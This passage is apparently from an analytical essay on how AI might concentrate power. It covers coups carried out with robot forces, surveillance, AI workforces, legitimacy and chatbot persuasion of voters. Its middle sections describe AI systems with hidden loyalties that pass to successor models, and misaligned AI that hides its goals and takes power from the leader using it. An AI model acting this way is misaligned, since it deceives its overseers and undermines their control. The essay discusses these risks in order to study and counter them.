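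Automation could reduce *W*. A ruler whose soldiers and tax inspectors are machines needs fewer human supporters, so the theory predicts that she will spend less on everyone else, even if she never uses the machines against them. The theory predicts the direction of this effect better than its size. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that the selectorate and the winning coalition are hard to identify in dictatorships without working formal institutions, and that existing measurements of them are flawed. The model also gives every supporter equal weight, so it would poorly describe a regime in which one engineer could disable the army.

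### How much safety there is in numbers

Suppose a plan needs *n* people, and each independently has a probability *q* of refusing to take part or disclosing it. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each person involved in a plan independently has a 1% chance of refusing or leaking it, the chance that at least one does is above 99.99% for a plan that needs 1,000 people and about 10% for a plan that needs 10.

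Independence is unrealistic, however. Singh's officers based their decisions on what they expected other officers to do, and soldiers in one unit share commanders and grievances. Suppose instead that nine times out of ten the mood favours the plan and each person has only a 0.01% chance of refusing, but one time in ten the mood is hostile and each has a 9.9% chance. The average is still 1%, but the results are very different:

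| People needed | At least one refusal, if independent | At least one refusal, with a shared mood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 19% |

When people's willingness to refuse rises and falls together, assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one refusal for a given average willingness. This is because (1 − *q*)^*n*, the chance that none of *n* people refuses when each refuses with probability *q*, is a convex function of *q*, so averaging it over high and low values of *q* gives a higher result than using the average *q*. In this example, the large plan is about three times as likely as the small one to meet a refusal, rather than about ten times as likely when independence is assumed.

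Shared moods also make mass refusal more likely. In the hostile case, about 99 of the 1,000 people refuse together, which would almost never happen if they decided independently. One person can end a plan by disclosing it months in advance, but one soldier in a thousand staying in barracks on the day makes little difference. The calculation is therefore a better guide to how hard a plan is to keep secret than to whether an army will fight.

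A thousand robots running the same AI model would probably obey or refuse an order together, so they count as roughly one participant in a plot. A plotter who could rely on the model would need only a few humans. But if its developers had successfully trained it to refuse unlawful orders, the plotter would lose the whole robot force at once.

### Three ways AI could replace cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out three risk factors. It concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as military planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

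The most straightforward danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority if the two conflict. Davidson thinks current American law might allow the military to program robots simply to obey the president as commander-in-chief. A president could also use loyal AI to replace civilian officials who delay or expose improper orders.

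AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the institution that uses them while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that made them. The authors are particularly worried that, if AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, one compromised generation could pass its loyalty on to the next, and eventually to systems that an army buys. In April 2025, they judged that secretly giving a prominent model such a loyalty would be very difficult, because the deceptive behaviour that developers could train into models was basic and easy to discover. Auditors may get better at finding hidden loyalties, but they will struggle if the company they are auditing has much stronger AI than they do.

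The remaining danger is that a few people get exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number of leading AI projects, and automation could reduce the number of people within each project who work with its best models. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of its models, so those who remained could command a very large workforce. A leader could use exclusive access to plan a political campaign or find gaps in a constitution, so the danger exists even if no army deploys robots.

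The three can reinforce one another. An executive whose AI researchers obey only him can more easily create hidden loyalties, and a large lead in capability makes those loyalties harder for others to find. Some safety measures also conflict with each other. Keeping a strong hacking model away from the public protects hospitals and banks from criminals, but it gives access only to the developer and the officials the developer chooses. The report therefore recommends sharing such capabilities with several independent groups, using them first to strengthen the defences of critical systems, and logging how people use them.

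### How far away this is

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) states that machine learning was already allowing autonomous weapons to replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. It warns that this lets leaders start wars while losing fewer of their own soldiers, and therefore with less political backlash. The public's unwillingness to lose soldiers would then be a weaker check on leaders, even if nobody ever attempted a coup.

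Forethought wrote in 2025 that military AI was designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for obeying the law, and that armed forces had not deployed autonomous systems widely enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. A drone can destroy a tank, but holding a capital means guarding buildings and detaining people, often for weeks. Better software alone would not make this possible, because an army also has to buy the machines, test them and learn to rely on them. But a plotter would not need the whole army to be automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

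Automated surveillance is closer, because it needs no robots. Existing AI models can already transcribe calls, translate messages and summarise long records, tasks that once required large numbers of clerks. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a government apply those powers to its opponents while leaving its friends alone. The remaining obstacles are mostly data, law and political will. But surveillance only finds people, and someone still has to arrest them, so in Arendt's terms AI could replace the informers well before it could replace the secret police.

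Forethought expected developers to withhold their most powerful hacking capabilities from the public, and noted that companies were already using new models internally for months before releasing them. This restricted access is an early form of the exclusive access Forethought describes. It would become dangerous in the way Forethought fears only if one group's model were far ahead of defenders' tools and there were autonomous forces worth taking over. The first condition would be hard to meet if several developers had models of similar strength. The assessments from 2025 are likely to go out of date soonest on hacking, because new models appear every few months, while a robot army would take years to build.

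### Objections and replies

The most obvious obstacle for a group that controlled some of a country's robots is the rest of its army, and possibly foreign armies. Davidson replies that 10% of an automated force could be enough if it were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. But the 90% might not stay passive. Human officers hesitate because they fear ending up on the losing side, whereas robots have no careers to protect, and their designers could instruct them to defend the elected government regardless of what was announced on the radio. A coup would then be less like Singh's coordination game and more like a battle, in which numbers matter. Armies therefore have a good reason to buy robots from several suppliers that don't all depend on the same AI.

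Machines also need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and the people who provide these can stop working. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because of widespread dissatisfaction. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the workers whose cooperation such a government needs. That would take robots in mines, power stations and chip factories as well as in the army, and some supplies would still come from abroad. In the meantime, a regime could threaten technicians, but Schelling's analysis implies that it would have to know what good work looked like to punish bad work. Dependence on supplies is therefore a strong obstacle while automation is partial, but would become much weaker if automation were ever complete.

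Unreliable AI could deter people from attempting a coup, since the leader may die if the system misreads an order or breaks down in unfamiliar conditions. Forethought agrees that people are less likely to use AI for a coup if it is obviously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, but worries more about AI that hides such goals. A leader might use such AI to seize power and then lose that power to it, so unreliability would not necessarily protect anyone else.

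Laws and purchasing rules offer more practical protection. Forethought proposes that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, that military AI should refuse illegal orders, and that autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch. More tentatively, it suggests barring these weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Armies may resist some of these rules. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* argues that weapons able to refuse orders would be "a non-starter", because armies want machines that extend their will. There is also no agreement on what a robot should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. Forethought expects that governments will find it hard to change the terms of their AI contracts alone, which seems optimistic when a government can also regulate the seller. Splitting command among several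 officers looks more promising, because armies already have a chain of command and the rule doesn't require a machine to interpret a constitution.

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely experienced even an attempt. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little, 2017) offers one explanation for why some governments are so secure. Once a government has survived, officers know that it is strong and expect one another not to rebel, so they may hold back however dissatisfied they become. Davidson adds that American soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Both explanations are about human soldiers, so the record is much weaker evidence that a democracy would be safe from coups if its army had none.

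Davidson's other reply is that elected leaders can take over a democracy from within, by filling the courts and legislature with supporters until nobody can stop them. He calls this an executive coup and gives Venezuela as the clearest case. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. The process was slow, and the country's future leader went to jail at one point. He needed many supporters and had to keep giving them reasons to support him. AI might reduce the need for supporters before any army has robot soldiers, since it could do much of the work of lawyers, campaign staff and officials.

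## The general ability to get things done

Most of what people want from an AI workforce is ordinary work, such as designing drugs, writing software or running a shipping company. This work takes goal-achieving capacity, the ability to carry out large and varied projects. A government that can take a census, build a dam and vaccinate a population has a lot of this capacity. A factory that makes only spoons has little of it, even if the spoons are excellent, because it can't do other kinds of work.

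### Is it a separate form of power?

The ability to achieve goals is a useful concept only in a narrow sense, as what an actor can accomplish with the labour, knowledge and equipment it directs. In a broader sense it could be another name for power, since money, soldiers and public trust all help an actor get what it wants. Listing it next to wealth would then count the same thing twice.

A laboratory might be able to cure malaria but unable to compel anybody. It can design the drug and test it on volunteers, which no army could do by force. If a health ministry refuses to license the drug, the laboratory can only argue or lower its price. A militia that holds a port might be in the opposite position, able to make every ship pay a toll but with nobody who can fix a broken crane.

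A person can also have wealth without the ability to get things done. Rudolf Laine of the blog No Set Gauge gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded his rocket company, Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later and had much less money for most of its history, yet it far outperformed Blue Origin. Laine doubts that Bezos could have prevented this, because he could not simply buy a team as good as SpaceX's.

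The general ability to get things done is therefore a form of power like the others, but it is unusual because it can produce the means of gaining them. A group that can organise any large project can also organise a weapons factory or an election campaign.

Using "power" for both the ability to coerce people and the ability to achieve goals makes it easy to miss the extra step from the second to the first. "AI will give a few companies enormous power" sounds like a warning that they will be able to order everyone else around, but the evidence given for it often shows only that they will get more done. 80,000 Hours argues first that automation could concentrate "the power to get stuff done", and then gives separate reasons why political power might follow, since owning very good AI does not automatically put someone in charge of a government.

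Using a single label also makes it harder to see which remedy suits which case. Sharing the laboratory's tools with fifty other laboratories would probably do good, but arming fifty more militias like the first would probably start a war. A regulator who watched only for coercion would overlook a company that could build an army within a year but had not begun.

### Turning money into labour

Earlier machines replaced one kind of work at a time, yet they still changed who held power. 80,000 Hours credits the printing press with helping to shift power from the church to city merchants. AI could replace many kinds of work at once. This would raise the share of income that goes to owners and let small groups take on projects that now need huge workforces, with the most gains going to groups that have the best AI. A developer that automated its own research might also pull far ahead, because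 each generation of AI would help build a better one.

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes what stops a billionaire today from turning money into unlimited labour. People have particular skills and refuse some kinds of work. Organisations stop becoming more efficient beyond a certain size, and it takes decades to raise new workers. An AI system can do many kinds of work, and its owner can copy it as long as there are chips to run the copies. Hadshar acknowledges that power would not become more concentrated if everyone gained equally. She expects the gains to be unequal because rich people can buy more computing power and some developers will have much better models than others.

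Laine argues that money has been an unreliable way to get human talent. Buyers who lack a skill find it hard to judge in others. Outstanding people are rare, and many care more about their field or their mission than about pay. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. AI labour would remove most of these obstacles. Once one AI system proves to be an excellent researcher, anyone who can afford the chips can run copies of it, without having to win it over to their mission. Laine concludes that money would buy results more effectively than ever. He expects the rich to gain more power to achieve physical and intellectual goals, though not necessarily more power over other people if liberal institutions stay strong.

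His examples are famous upsets, which people remember because the poorer side won. Rich firms often do get the talent they want, and Laine complains that quantitative finance firms hire many of Britain's best science graduates. His forecast also overlooks that if every buyer can run the same excellent researcher, copies of it give nobody an advantage over a rival with as many chips. The outcome then depends on who has more chips and who has better ideas for using them. Knowledge still seems to matter a good deal. Anthropic found that its coding agents do more good work for users who understand the subject, and that the agents don't replace that understanding. A billionaire who can't recognise a good rocket engineer might also struggle to tell whether his AI engineers had designed a good rocket.

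It is very unclear when AI could do enough kinds of work for any of this to happen on a large scale. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Their even-odds date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

### An estimate of billions of AI workers

Forethought has tried to estimate how large an AI workforce one project could run by 2030. The calculation has two steps:

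number of copies = *C* ÷ *b*

equivalent human workers = number of copies × (8,760 ÷ 1,800)

*C* is the number of calculations the project's chips perform each second, and *b* is the number one copy needs each second to work at human speed. Forethought takes *b* from estimates of the human brain's computing power, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Its main illustration gives 1 to 10 billion copies. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker works about 1,800, so each copy counts as almost five people and the total is equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers.

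Forethought also gives a much wider range, from 5 million to 50 billion workers. The top is 10,000 times the bottom, the same ratio as between the highest and lowest estimates of the brain's computing power. If those estimates account for all the uncertainty, *C* is about 10²³, and a middle value of 10¹⁵ for the brain gives 100 million copies, or about 500 million workers. On that assumption, the number of workers reaches the billions only if the brain's computing power is near the low end of its range.

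The calculation also assumes that AI in 2030 will need no more computation than a person's brain to do the same work. If it needed 100 times as much, 1 billion copies would shrink to 10 million. The assumption could also be too cautious, since future AI might be more efficient than the brain. Even the bottom of the range, 5 million AI workers, would give one organisation a workforce a quarter the size of the one in research and development worldwide, which is about 20 million people.

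The same chips could instead run fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do as much thinking in one day as a person does in 30 eight-hour days. That could be more useful than a larger workforce for problems that are hard to divide among many workers.

### What small teams have done with AI agents

Far fewer agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using software tools) were at work in 2026 than in these estimates, but some small groups got a lot done with them. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used them to translate Bun, a program of 535,496 lines that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once. At least two copies checked each piece of code that another had written. Sumner monitored them and corrected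 their instructions. Early on, the copies kept interfering with each other's files, so he banned the commands responsible.

The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Users later found 19 new bugs, which his team fixed. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 files from the new version inside Anthropic's coding program, a sign that the new version was already in wide use. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

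His figures allow a rough check on how Forethought counts workers. Its method counts 64 copies running around the clock as about 310 full-time workers. Doing three years of work in 11 days would take about 100 engineers, so each hour of AI work replaced about 20 minutes of an engineer's time. This estimate depends on one person's guess, and the job suited AI unusually well because Bun already had automatic tests with more than a million checks. The agents could use them to find out whether their code worked without asking anyone.

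Anthropic has also tried agents on research. In a test described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours on an AI safety problem and used about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. At normal working hours, the two researchers would have worked about 80 hours between them, so the agents put in roughly ten times as many hours, but they did so in less than four days.

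The evidence from a much larger group of programmers is less impressive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The gains shrank at almost every step between writing code and releasing a finished product:

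| Measure | Level after adopting all the tools (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The study can't measure software that companies write for their own use, where some of the largest gains could be.

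The amount of code written is a bad measure of the ability to achieve goals. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Software is also where agents have done best so far. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software accounts for close to half of the actions agents take with tools.

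### What stands between labour and results

**Human review.** Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the stages that people still do, such as checking code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs have equal weight and human effort stays at 1, the constant-elasticity formula gives

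*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the amount of AI work and *Y* is output. Doubling *X* from 1 to 2 raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of AI work raises it by only 26%. Equal weights are just an illustration, but other weights would also produce a ceiling as long as human effort has some weight.

The ceiling disappears if AI can also do the later stages. Sumner avoided it by using automatic tests and AI reviewers. Nobody has a million ready-made checks for a new drug or a foreign policy, so people will probably keep reviewing that work for longer.

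**Computing power.** Sumner's bill works out at about $10 per agent per hour. At that price, running 1 billion copies for a year would cost around $86 trillion, more than three quarters of world output. A developer can run its own models for less than it charges the public, and prices may fall a long way by 2030. But the cost would have to fall about a thousandfold, to $86 billion a year, before a very large company might be able to afford it.

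**Physical work.** Even if the malaria laboratory could design a thousand drugs in a day, it would still have to wait for patients to recover. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. It also says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

**Permission.** Sumner could replace more than half a million lines of code because he runs the project. Someone who wanted to do the same to a bank's payment system would have to convince the bank, and probably its regulator. Governments can also block access to the tools. The Bun port relied on an early version of Anthropic's Fable model, and *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls made Fable unavailable for a time. Better AI may weaken the other limits without anyone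 deciding that it should, but this one weakens only if people grant permission or can no longer enforce a refusal.

### Whether wide access would spread the gains

If companies keep competing to sell their best models, customers as well as developers will become better able to achieve their goals. 80,000 Hours thinks this could even out differences in ability between people. Open-weight models could spread this ability further. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models, and no company can cut off a user who already has a copy.

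The best open models have usually trailed the best closed ones. How much a given lag matters depends on the speed of progress. If the amount of work a model can do with the same chips doubles every *D* months, the leader gets 2^(*L*/*D*) times as much work from each chip as a group whose model is *L* months behind. With a six-month lag and a doubling every year, that is about 1.4 times as much. If AI research were automated and the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would give the leader 64 times as much. Open models therefore do a lot to disperse power while progress is gradual, but would do little in the sudden acceleration that worries 80,000 Hours most.

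How much a delay matters also depends on the goal. A company that wants to translate its software can wait six months and lose little, but six months could be decisive for someone racing to find a flaw in a rival's computer systems.

A group also needs chips to turn access to a model into a workforce. If two groups have the same model, the one with twice as many chips has twice the AI workforce. Three companies control most of the world's AI computing capacity. Small users can rent some of it, and open models help keep the price down because many firms can offer the same model. 80,000 Hours suggests that if developers spent less on training and more on computation for each answer, more companies could afford to build leading models. But the best answers would then go to whoever could pay for the most computation.

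Even if open models are only slightly behind closed ones, the gap may grow. Open models also give criminals capabilities that nobody can take back, so developers and governments will have more reason to stop publishing them as they become stronger. Outsiders also can't see some of the gap. Sumner, for example, had a version of Fable that the public did not.

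## Legitimacy and public standing: can they be concentrated at all?

A regulator can stop an AI company from replacing a bank's payment system even if she has much less money and far fewer agents than the company. She can do this because the bank, the courts and the police accept that the decision is hers. AI could make the company richer and more capable without changing what any of them accept. Whether AI could also concentrate acceptance depends on what people are accepting.

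### A belief, a right and a reputation

A king has descriptive legitimacy if his subjects believe he has the right to rule, but normative legitimacy only if he actually has that right. Public standing is separate from both, since voters who strongly dislike their prime minister usually still accept her right to hold office.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that Weber thought belief in legitimacy could rest on tradition (the order has existed for a long time), charisma (people have faith in the ruler personally) or legality (people trust the rules under which the ruler governs).

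The political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber recorded what people believe without asking whether their beliefs justify the ruler's power. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he proposed three tests of legitimacy. First, the ruler must have gained power, and must use it, according to established rules. Second, beliefs that rulers and ruled share must justify those rules. Third, the ruled must express consent through actions such as voting or swearing an oath. A usurper who forged his family tree would fail the first test even if all his subjects believed in him.

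### An elected government, a founder and an AI adviser

Weber's grounds and Beetham's tests give very different results for three actors who might all have a lot of influence:

| | Elected government | Popular company founder | AI system whose advice officials follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber's ground | Mainly legality | Charisma, plus legality inside the company | None of its own |
| Conformity to rules | Yes, if it won fairly and obeys the law | Yes, inside the company | Only if the law lets officials rely on it |
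| Justification by shared beliefs | Yes, if winners and losers both accept elections | For running a business, but not for governing | For giving advice, but not for deciding |
| Expressed consent | Voting | Employees take jobs, but the public has agreed to nothing | Officials choose to use it, but the public may not know |

A government can pass all three tests and still be unpopular. A founder with millions of admirers has no authority to give them orders, because people who buy his product have not agreed to be ruled by him.

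Suppose an official would grant 60% of a certain group of licences on her own judgement, but grants 95% of them when an AI adviser recommends approval. By Dahl's measure, whoever decides what the AI recommends has a power of 0.35 over her decisions, the difference between the two rates. Applicants accept the result because the official signed it, so the AI needs no legitimacy of its own. If one company's system advised a hundred ministries, the company could influence all of them while each ministry kept its own legitimacy.

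The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority can be used to argue for giving such a system real authority. In his account, the normal way to show that someone has authority over others is to show that they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following that person's directives than by using their own judgement. An AI would seem to meet this condition if a tax official made fewer mistakes by always following it. Raz later added that acting correctly on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. That may be true of calculating a tax bill, but it is much less clear for choosing who should pay more tax.

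Many people seem to draw a similar line. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims, and they largely wanted a human to review what it did. For tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable.

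### Many can be trusted, but only one can have the last word

Trust, unlike money, can be given to one institution without taking it from another. A patient can trust her doctor, her bank and her country's courts all at once, and she can start trusting a chatbot without trusting any of them less. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports that across 12 countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35% trusted the United States and 34% trusted the European Union. Respondents answered a separate question about each power, so they could trust all three or none.

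Trust can still become concentrated in one institution if others lose it. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 80 trust the court, 80 trust the newspaper and 80 trust an AI company. The company then has a third of the trust placed in the three. If trust in the court and the newspaper falls to 10 people each, the company's share rises to 80%, even though no more people trust it than before.

The recognised right to give final orders can't be shared so easily. A ruling organisation normally issues directives and makes itself their arbiter and enforcer, according to the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy*. If two courts claim the final say on a case and disagree, the police can't carry out both rulings. Countries therefore divide the right by subject. In the United States, Congress sets taxes, the president commands the armed forces and the courts decide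 what the law means. Descriptive legitimacy becomes more concentrated when people accept that one holder has the final say on more subjects or over more territory. A widely disliked president could concentrate it by taking over the power to tax, if people accepted his right to do so. An AI company could become the most trusted organisation in the country without people accepting that it has the final say on anything.

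Normative legitimacy, the right to rule, doesn't grow with the number of people who believe in it, and philosophers disagree about whether one ruler's could be unlimited. For Hobbes, a sovereign who protected people was legitimate even if they had submitted out of fear, so one ruler could have nearly all the authority there was. Locke thought authority came from consent and ended when a ruler overstepped natural law, so nobody could have a right to absolute power. If Locke was right, everyone could believe an actor was legitimate and it would still have only a limited right to rule.

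### What the public thought in 2026

American polls give little sign that AI companies are building up public standing. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from a consultancy that advises clients on public opinion, describes a May survey of 1,566 registered voters. Asked which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. Google came first with 10%, though 54% named it as the company they trusted most for online search, so a company's reputation in one area evidently doesn't carry over automatically to another. Because respondents could give only one answer, the AI question doesn't measure how many of them trust Google at all.

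Other answers in the poll don't have this limitation. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably by an average of 20 points, but they viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI unfavourably by 20 to 42 points. All eight chief executives had negative ratings, ranging from −3 for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to −66 for Zuckerberg, with Amodei at −33 and Altman at −51. In a May poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) found that large majorities thought AI companies were promoting AI partly to give themselves more power. In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people tended not to think these companies would manage AI responsibly on their own.

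Public confidence in government was not much higher. Two-thirds of respondents in the May CBS poll doubted that US government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. It also found that they most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to do the regulating, though such experts have no power to make law.

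The Veleonis poll also shows that people can distrust an institution and still want it to act. It found that 58% of voters favoured more federal regulation of AI and 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. These figures add up to 141%, so at least 41% of voters must have held both views. Some of them may have had federal agencies in mind, but agencies get their powers from laws that Congress passes.

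Opinions elsewhere vary too much for a single conclusion. Pew Research Center found that about eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with roughly four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. Of the three foreign powers Pew asked about, the EU was the most trusted in 2025 and China in 2026, but Pew surveyed different countries in the two years, so the difference may not reflect a change of opinion.

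### Persuasion at scale

An AI company or a government could use AI to change such opinions directly, and researchers have tested this possibility most. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered each design before collecting data. In the first three experiments, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a leading AI model, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

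AI moved people about 13 points towards the position it argued for, more than any group of humans did:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

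The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only one point, which could have been chance.

AI seems to out-persuade human debaters by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

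In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour too, including signing real petitions.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance. They detected no effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. Earlier studies followed up sooner and found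 more of the effect left. According to The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States.

A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot, whereas experiments pay them to. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with campaign videos in two experiments with 10,417 people and found them about equally persuasive. It estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. However, traditional campaigns were much easier to expand. The models in this study are now old, and *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) describes later research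 in which a short conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent presidential elections. Even that may not change many election results. *On or off topic?* cites work by Kalla and Broockman which found that campaign messages have very little effect on results, and sometimes none, because voters hear so many of them.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that most people will continue to follow little political news and that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult. This forecast is reasonable for campaigns that have to compete for attention. It is less reassuring about an AI assistant that people already consult every day, because nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain changes in opinion.

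A chatbot may persuade people even if the company that makes it has a bad reputation. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was just as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human. Explanations may protect people more than labels do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that brief warnings reduced persuasive effects by 48% across two experiments with 3,208 people.

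Better persuasion need not concentrate influence if everyone has it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one. But large organisations can afford more of it, and the companies that build the models could decide which positions their systems will argue for. The companies' control matters more here because, even if all users had equal access, it would give a few suppliers influence over every side of an argument.

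### Control of information and advice

A company can influence people without trying to persuade them if they come to it with questions. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but it compared the candidates. On immigration, it described the sitting senator's record in some detail but said less about her challenger, who had published less on the subject. A difference like that can help one candidate even if no one at the company intends it.

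An AI system's reach can matter more than how strongly it affects each person, as *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues about digital content in general. A campaign chatbot that moves people by 12.9 points but reaches 1% of voters shifts average opinion by 0.13 points. Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) cites an estimate that 60% of Americans read the AI summaries in search results. If those summaries moved readers by half a point, average opinion would shift by 0.3 points. Readers don't have to seek out the summaries, because they appear above the search results.

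So far the clearest problem is that chatbots give wrong answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven major chatbots by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On questions about voting, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its programming interface. The researchers replied that their comparison with the ordinary website gave similar results.

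Errors like these don't consistently favour anyone, but they show that one supplier's mistake can reach a great many voters at once, and so could a deliberate bias. AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, so outsiders would find a slight bias hard to detect. Some owners are open about their bias. Myers and Rosenbluth cite Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, as an explicit attempt to reflect its owner's views. Nyhan and colleagues worry more about governments that control AI development and could build their preferred account of events into the technology.

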